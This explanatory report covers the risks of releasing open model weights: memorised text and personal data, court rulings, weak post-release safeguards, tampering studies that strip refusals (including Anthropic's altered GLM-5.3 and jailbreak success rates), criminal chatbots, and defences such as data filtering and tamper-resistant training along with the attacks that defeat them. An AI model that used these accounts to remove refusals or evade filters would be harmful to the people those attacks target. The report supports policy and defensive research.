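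When a developer releases only a finished model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, investigators can't compare it with its base model to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. They can still test whether a particular text was in the training data or try to extract text from the model. Meta and DeepSeek have published base models alongside post-trained ones, which leaves their post-training data more open to study.

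Recipients who publish their own fine-tuned versions are more at risk of having their training data recovered than most original developers. The base model is usually public, the fine-tuning data is often small enough for the model to memorise, and a LoRA adapter records how fine-tuning changed the weights. If a hospital fine-tunes Llama on patient notes and publishes the result, outsiders have what they need to start trying to recover the notes.

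### When passing on weights may be copying

If the weights contain a copy of a protected work, giving someone the file may count as distributing that work. Two European courts ruled differently on this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

The English case, decided on 4 November, concerned Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a download could count as an import, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. But she rejected the claim because the model "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)" (quoted by the law firm DWF, 2025), and in her view a model is not a copy merely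 because copies were used to make it.

On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights hold them only as numbers that determine probabilities. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because that exception permits copying for analysis, but the model had kept the lyrics themselves.

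The two courts had different evidence, so their reasoning conflicts less than the results suggest. GEMA could show that the model output lyrics almost word for word. Getty's argument did not depend on stored images. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* that Getty maintains an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. The English ruling therefore leaves open a claim against a model that does contain a work, and evidence like that for Llama 3.1 70B and Harry Potter would be an obvious basis for one.

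Both cases went to appeal. A High Court judge gave Getty permission in December 2025, and the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the German music site laut.de, reports that the court barred Suno from reproducing certain songs or training on them without permission. The case involved six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Whether the model stores the songs was again a central question, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026). The Suno ruling was not final either.

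American courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is a derivative of the books it trained on, but Cooper and colleagues think their results strengthen it for some books. If Llama 3.1 70B counts as a copy of the Harry Potter book, a million downloads could mean a million infringing distributions. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, and a court could order infringing copies destroyed. The developer could still argue fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. That defence may be harder for published weights, because the model is the product itself rather than only an internal step towards new text. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than hosted ones, and suggest that lawmakers may want to protect them. They add that authors would struggle to bring this claim as a group because memorisation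 varies so much between books.

A recipient who republishes the weights, or a fine-tuned version of them, also passes on whatever text they contain. Without the training data, the recipient has no list of works to check.

### Personal data in the weights

Weights can also contain facts about people. Baidoo and Diboo describe a measure called exposure, which compares a secret with every other value it could have had:

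exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

Suppose an investigator knows all but the last four digits of someone's phone number. The investigator can use the weights to compute a probability for each of the 10,000 possible endings. If the true ending ranks as the most probable, its exposure is 13.3 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 5,000th, its exposure is 1 bit, about what chance would give.

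The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. Hamburg's regulator had argued that July that language models do not store personal data. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant, considering any means they are reasonably likely to use. Otherwise EU data protection law can apply to the model itself. Publishing the weights makes this test harder to pass, because outsiders can calculate the exact probability the model assigns to a piece of text, fine-tune the model to reproduce memorised text, and keep trying as methods improve. The board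 also expects a company that deploys another developer's model to check appropriately whether the developer created it by processing personal data unlawfully. Without access to the training data, the company must rely largely on the developer's documentation and its own attempts at extraction.

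## What happens to safeguards and misuse once others hold the weights?

When a company hosts a model, most of the safeguards are programs or procedures that the company runs separately from the model, so they are not included when it publishes the weights.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Link each user to a name, payment card or organisation, and keep the riskiest uses for approved customers | None |
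| Filters on requests and answers | Separate classifiers block harmful text on its way in or out | Absent unless the recipient installs them |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for misuse across many conversations and close accounts | None; the developer sees nothing |
| Trained refusals | The model itself declines harmful requests | Present in the weights, but removable |
| Updates and withdrawal | The developer can fix or retire the model for everyone at once | Affect later downloads only |

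A made-up example shows how much the layers do together. Suppose trained refusals miss 10% of harmful requests, and filters on requests and answers each miss 20% of what reaches them. If the misses are independent, only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4% of harmful requests succeed. Someone who could try 1,000 times would still have a 98% chance of at least one success, so the host also has to limit the attempts. If it notices one bad request in twenty and closes the account, it has a 92% chance of catching that person within 50 tries. A recipient with the weights starts at 10%, with no limit on attempts, before changing anything in the model. (In practice the misses overlap, because wording that fools one layer may well fool another.)

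Account checks matter most for skills that serve both attack and defence, such as hacking. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), without stating a malicious purpose. The model never refused, in sessions of up to 300 turns. UK AISI and CAISI likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks.

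A criminal and a tester hired to probe a company's defences may send identical requests, so refusals and filters cannot reliably distinguish between them. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for such testing, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer cannot impose that requirement on people who already have the weights.

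### Why trained refusals are weak protection

A downloaded model still refuses some requests because post-training builds refusals into the weights. But refusals affect only whether the model uses its knowledge and don't remove that knowledge. A model learns chemistry and programming from trillions of tokens of pretraining text, and its developer then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it which requests to decline. In the invented two-weight model from earlier, w drove answering and v drove refusing. If v shrank to zero, the model would stop refusing, and w would be unchanged.

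Evidence from real models is less tidy, but it also suggests that a model can lose its refusals and keep its underlying abilities. R1 1776 lost its political refusals and kept its mathematics scores. The classifier that Cao and colleagues built could still recognise harmful requests in models that had largely stopped refusing them. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so it is unsurprising that people can remove them on purpose. Developers can try to limit the knowledge itself by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

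Removing safeguards can take minutes and very little data, according to a UK AI Security Institute finding cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely removal succeeds by trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It searched 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, about 7,500 runs in all. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

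All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against misuse or tampering. The researchers counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some models looked harmful to the judge but had lost so much ability that they might have been little use to an attacker.

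These are worst-case figures, since each is the highest score from up to 360 runs on one model. An amateur who tried once could easily get a lower score, but for a published model the best attempt matters most, because whoever makes it can share the result. The automated judge is a bigger limitation because it grades how convincing an answer is without checking whether the instructions would work. Models this small may also know too little to help with the most serious harms. Tests of GLM-5.3, which is about a hundred times larger, provide some of the missing evidence.

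### GLM-5.3: a developer's precautions and what became of them

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with 753 billion weights, on 14 August 2026. It made the model by giving GLM-5.2 more post-training. Axios reports that Z.ai trained it to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments. Its ability to exploit flaws also grew, by more than the company had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Z.ai's own tests, its score on the exploit-building test ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 already had the base on which Z.ai built these skills, though few recipients could match the company's computing power and supply of training tasks.

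During the two-week delay before it published the weights, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but the screening and monitoring systems are separate and work only where somebody chooses to run them.

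The licence gave little extra protection. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai had not announced a licence for the full GLM-5.3 at launch.

CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published one on 29 September. Both used ExploitBench, which is built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to pass a series of milestones, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the two assessments. The table adds Z.ai's own result.

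| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitGym, another exploit-building test | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) |
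| Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 4% | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

GLM-5.3 looks well behind American models in CAISI's figures but nearly level with one in Anthropic's, partly because of how the tests were scored. ExploitBench has 16 milestones, so a model that passes ten of them on one flaw earns 62.5% under partial credit and nothing when only complete exploits count. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, while CAISI used the best American score. Anthropic's version of ExploitBench cannot distinguish GLM-5.3 from Mythos Preview, because a difference of six successes in 410 attempts is well within chance. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the best American models overall.

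The two assessments are therefore compatible. GLM-5.3 trailed the newest closed models but could build some complete exploits by itself. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on Anthropic's test with open-source programs. In a separate trial, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. This took one day and less than an hour of an Anthropic researcher's attention. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In October, the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

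Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's refusals by trying three techniques 50 times each in a simulated setting. One needed only a prompt and got the model to comply 64% of the time. The other two require control over the model or the software that runs it, and worked 92% and 100% of the time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. The prompt failed, and users of Anthropic's hosted service cannot attempt the other two. The comparison fairly shows what the public can do with each product, but it is a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse.

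Anthropic then made a permanently altered version. The original had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. The work took about 2,200 chip-hours, which cost roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. By the figures given earlier, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 26 million chip-hours, roughly 12,000 times as many. Other people had put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

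The main practical barrier is the cost of running such a large model. Even at 8 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 fills the memory of ten H100 chips. An attacker can't run it on a laptop but can rent the machines. Attackers with less money can use the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, which turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40.

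Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and Anthropic's report asks governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk says the concern can be both genuine and convenient. Vonk also notes that Anthropic called the release one "without meaningful safeguards" and did not mention the two-week delay. Z.ai did take precautions, but the one released with the weights proved easy to undo. Outsiders can check this because they have the same weights as Anthropic, but they cannot repeat the Mythos Preview half of the comparison and must take Anthropic's word for it.

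Z.ai responds that the same skills help people secure their systems. Alongside GLM-5.3, it launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company's ledger lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. The count is Z.ai's own, and each flaw remains a danger until somebody fixes it. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

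### How much misuse is documented

The tests above show what people could do with a released model. Evidence of what they have done is harder to find, and its quality varies greatly by type of misuse.

The strongest evidence concerns synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and others, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such images. In 2023, analysts at the IWF, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it taken down, examined 11,108 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a single month. They judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law.

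These figures measure actual harm, because trained analysts examined the images and the images themselves are illegal. Some depict real children, including past victims of abuse. The figures cover only what analysts could find, and a picture does not always show which model made it. The link to open-weight models is still plausible, because an offender can run one privately and adapt it to produce material that a hosted service would try to block.

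The evidence on criminal chatbots is thinner. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 research by Vitaly Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, as evidence that people have adapted open-weight models specifically for malicious tasks. Simonovich examined two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT and traced one to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other appeared to run on xAI's hosted model Grok, with instructions designed to bypass its safeguards, so criminals can build such products on hosted models too. The research shows that the chatbots were on sale, but it doesn't establish how many victims they led to or whether buyers found them better than ordinary tools.

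Counts of models with their refusals removed are even weaker evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues put the number of such text models in the thousands. A 2025 survey by Bahrad Sokhansanj identified 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models. In tests of a sample, the modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with about 19% for unmodified ones. Many repositories hold repackaged copies of the same model, so the number of distinct models is smaller. People also have lawful reasons to use modified models, such as writing violent fiction, testing security or studying the models themselves. The counts show that removal is common and that anyone can get the modified models, but they don't measure what people do with them after downloading.

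Opinions on hacking are similarly divided. After GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' fears that attacks would become cheaper and easier, and also the view that the AI-written malware found so far was poor. The security commentator Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that private access to such a model could transform criminal groups, because a few people could direct teams of hacking agents through every stage of an attack. This is a forecast, and Saxe's examples of AI-run hacking come from Anthropic's reports about its own hosted model.

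Anthropic could write those reports because it can examine how people use Claude. They show that determined attackers sometimes get past a hosted model's safeguards, but that the host can detect them, close their accounts and warn others. Nobody keeps comparable records for downloaded models, and investigators will often be unable to tell which model, if any, an attacker used. A shortage of documented attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and no evidence that they are common.

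Earlier test results were more reassuring than recent ones. In July, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might therefore exceed the threat. Even then, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though that network had no active defenders. The July result is no longer a good guide to what downloadable models can do, because Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so well in AISI's December tests.

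### The argument that restriction can reduce safety

Some researchers and commentators reply that withholding weights also has a cost in safety, because outsiders need them for testing and defence.

There is good evidence that publishing weights helps independent testing. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were out, they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. CrowdStrike's discovery of R1's insecure code and Hossain and colleagues' survey of tampering also depended on published weights. Casper and colleagues add that R1's release let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

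However, testing does not always require publishing the weights. CAISI has tested American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Governments can get such access by agreement, but universities and small security companies usually cannot.

Defenders benefit most from open weights when their data is too sensitive to send elsewhere. A hospital or bank can use a downloaded model to examine its own code and vulnerability reports without showing them to a supplier. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* makes this point and warns that the organisation must then provide its own access controls, logging and monitoring.

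There is strong evidence that AI can help defenders, but less evidence that they need published weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview while keeping its weights private, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That is over four times as many as in Z.ai's ledger, although the two totals may not measure the same things. Restricted access also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have an equally capable model. AISI's July estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind suggests that defenders would have four to seven months. But the developer chooses who takes part, and may leave out a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program.

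Gomes argues more broadly that restricting access to weights without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards unofficial channels and foreign suppliers, where oversight is weaker, and would hurt poorer countries most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the chips AI needs, so adapting somebody else's weights may be the only practical way for many other countries to build their own systems.

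The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 security leaders in which 69% suspected or knew that employees were using banned public AI tools. Both show people evading restrictions, but on chips and office software, not on model weights. Gomes also notes that Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the refusals of its hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. Closed weights don't guarantee safety, but a host can screen fine-tuning data, inspect the resulting model and shut the service down, which it can't do once the weights are on someone else's computer.

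A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on strengthening their systems' defences. Even if criminals eventually get every capability, a delay of some months is valuable when defenders use it to fix flaws. The delay's value depends on how much a particular release adds to what attackers already have, which is called its marginal risk. The argument for focusing on defence is much weaker for abuse imagery, because a modified image generator has no protective use comparable to finding and fixing a software flaw.

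## Can limits be built into the weights?

Removing a model's refusals gives access to what the model has already learned, so it reveals nothing about a dangerous subject the model never learned. Training-data filtering removes material on such a subject before training begins. Only the original developer can do this, because only the developer chooses the pretraining text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists data curation as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that give testers full access.

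### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of filtering. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats from the training data.

Their filter has two stages. First, the team used a Llama model to list technical terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then searched all the training text for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to raise concern and stayed in without further review. In the second stage, a small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, classified the rest by whether they dealt with the subject. A school textbook that mentions pathogens could therefore stay in. The word search takes little compute, and because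 it left so few documents to classify, the classifier needed only 0.83% as many operations as training the model.

The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught. In the final part of pretraining, which used higher-quality text, it removed 9.36% of documents, while the version with the classifier removed 4.96%. Both versions used the word search alone for the main part, where they removed 8.42% of documents, many of them harmless.

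The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, when guessing should score 25%, so the researchers kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not measurably drop.

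The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the main comparison, circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on a chosen subject. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking quickly, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters because ordinary recipients can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

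### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous material that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models worse at using the supplied text, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure how much a model's ignorance matters here. Human experts search better than novices, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test on large models.

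A recipient with suitable data can also teach the model the filtered subject. The 305 million tokens used in the attack are about 1/1,800 of the model's original training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such run at about $50. Finding the data is likely to be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar. As a precaution, they did not publish the text they had removed, because it would have been a convenient training set for undoing the filter.

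The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* quotes Casper, one of the researchers, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim is stronger than the evidence allows. The paper calls 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and two later studies found the models easier to retrain.

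*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted the training steps needed to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio. At one learning rate, the strongly filtered model had still not passed after 510 steps, while the post-training defences had all failed within about 70. At a higher rate, it passed after about 126 steps, only twice as many as the best of the other defences. The comparison is rough because the other defences protected a different model, Llama 3.1 8B.

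The second study, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), is more damaging. The researchers rewrote the models' weights in an equivalent form that left their answers unchanged, then retrained them. The filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear or reverse. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. However, their attack was short, and the filtered model still scored somewhat lower on questions outside the attacker's training set. The result is good evidence that counting training steps is an unreliable measure of safety, but it doesn't show that the filtered model contained the knowledge before retraining.

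### Why it did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also limited the biology in the training data for gpt-oss, with less success. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused its filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests.

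The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn plenty from half a dataset. If 200 documents explain a technique, the model still sees 100 of them. Deep Ignorance, by contrast, removed everything that its word search caught. The tests also differed. OpenAI's included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which requires general reasoning and ordinary biology that nobody had tried to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Wallace and colleagues suggest, more reassuringly, that if twice as much biology text made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by putting the text back.

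### Which abilities filtering suits

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that few documents contain. A model cannot easily work out the details of a specialised laboratory technique from general text, so removing the documents that explain it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering out a whole field of science seems to last better than filtering out a narrow topic, perhaps because documents on related topics supply what a narrow filter removes.

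A developer can't prevent a model from complying with harmful requests by removing a particular set of documents, because refusing is a tendency and complying takes no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. One proposed reason is that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

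Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out for a different reason, which is that people who look for flaws in a program and the programmers who repair them both need to know how software handles memory, passwords and unexpected input. A filter broad enough to remove that knowledge would probably make the model worse at ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate hacking knowledge from ordinary programming knowledge. Filtering would also miss what a model learns by practice, as GLM-5.3 did in post-training.

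### Results from 2026

The 2026 experiments used models no larger than those in Deep Ignorance, but they compared several sizes, which gives some idea of the trend as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They filtered single tokens as well as whole documents. Token filtering can remove a single mention of food poisoning from an article about greenhouses and keep the rest.

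Filtering had more effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Token filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning applied after training, and attackers needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to do it. For document filtering, the kind used in Deep Ignorance, they needed only 1.5 times as many as for unlearning.

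Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After a little refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused almost as many ordinary questions as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It distinguished poorly between two medical specialties, so a developer could not use this method to permit one and refuse the other.

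Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. This filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more as models grew, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost ability also cost more for larger models, but even for the largest it took only 12 to 20 hours on an H100, or $47 to $79, once the researchers had the missing sequences.

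Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than leaving medicine out. They removed the documents with the most medical content, a fifth of all tokens, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step with the training rule reversed on some of the removed text. Some unlearning methods do this to a finished model, but they did it during the model's initial training. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one.

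| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Retraining the largest model took 20 times as much compute after suppression as after document filtering alone, and this gap grew with model size. The compute needed is still tiny. At six operations per weight per token, training on 2.09 million tokens takes an H100 about half a minute. These figures are also for predicting medical papers, which is an easier target than answering medical questions. On question tests, the suppressed model still scored below the document-filtered one after about 16 million tokens of retraining, though by then it did no worse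 than the token-filtered one.

Filtering depends on correct labels, and a developer with trillions of tokens will miss some documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that is less affected by such mistakes. During training, documents labelled as dangerous update only a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. Once those weights begin to specialise, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly update them too. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the developer can also keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one.

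It is unclear how far this applies to the models people worry about most. GLM-5.3 has over 100 times as many weights as the Deep Ignorance models. Several large developers filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details.

### Training against a simulated attacker

A developer can also take a finished model and train it to be hard to retrain. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method TAR. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous material. The defence then adjusts the original weights so that the attack would work less well, and the cycle repeats. This is an optimisation on two levels:

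Inner level: θ′ = θ after k steps of fine-tuning on dangerous data

Outer level: choose θ to minimise λ₁ · L_resist(θ′) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

L_resist is low if the attacked copy still fails at the dangerous task, and L_keep is low if the original still does well at everything else. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. Without L_keep, the defence could succeed by filling the weights with noise. Solving this exactly would require calculating how each change to θ affects every step the attacker takes. TAR avoids this by treating the attacker's changes as a fixed amount added to θ.

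The choice of L_resist mattered. When the team rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding the model for staying uncertain about the next token worked better, and eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step.

A toy model with two weights shows how such a defence is possible. The model computes y = a·b·x, and the dangerous skill requires a·b to equal 1. If b = 0, the output is zero for any a and x. An attacker trains the model on x = 1 and y = 1, using squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The first step moves b from 0 to 0.2a, so a·b rises to 0.2 if a is 1, but to only 0.00002 if a is 0.01. The two versions behave identically on release, but the second is much slower to retrain. TAR is designed to find weights like the second version's.

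Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards, called TAR, survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with up to 26 different attacks. In wider tests, however, Hossain and colleagues found that current defences largely fail when the attacker can try many settings, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found that varying the learning rate defeated TAR and nine other methods.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also proved a limit on a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down. An attacker who understands the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger. The extra size needed grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the speed-up factor, so even a much stronger defence requires a comparatively small increase. The limit applies to their own defence, which had stopped ordinary fine-tuning at every learning rate they tried. They still consider such methods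 useful for preventing accidental damage, where nobody is trying to get round them.

### Releasing weights in altered form

Other schemes change the file so that it runs only as the developer permits. TaylorMLP, proposed in 2024, replaces some of the weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum that approximates a function near a chosen point x₀:

f(x₀ + d) ≈ f(x₀) + f′(x₀) · d + ½ f″(x₀) · d² + …

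Recipients can compute the model's answers from the coefficients without the original weights. The extra arithmetic makes the model up to eight times slower. This is deliberate, because a slow public copy is good enough for trying the model out but awkward for large-scale misuse, and the developer can keep the fast version for approved users.

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a scheme like this would have to guarantee. At a minimum, nobody should be able to recover the original weights. A stronger scheme would also prevent people from running the model at full speed without them. TaylorMLP failed the minimum requirement, because the researchers devised an attack that recovered the original weights.

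TaylorMLP's designers assumed, but did not prove, that the transformation was hard to reverse. A simple example shows the risk. Near x = 0, the function e^(wx) has the Taylor series 1 + wx + ½w²x² + …, so anyone who sees the coefficient of x can read off w. TaylorMLP hides the weights more thoroughly than that, but its coefficients are still computed from them. Even if the weights were perfectly hidden, a recipient could use the model's answers to train another model, a process called distillation.

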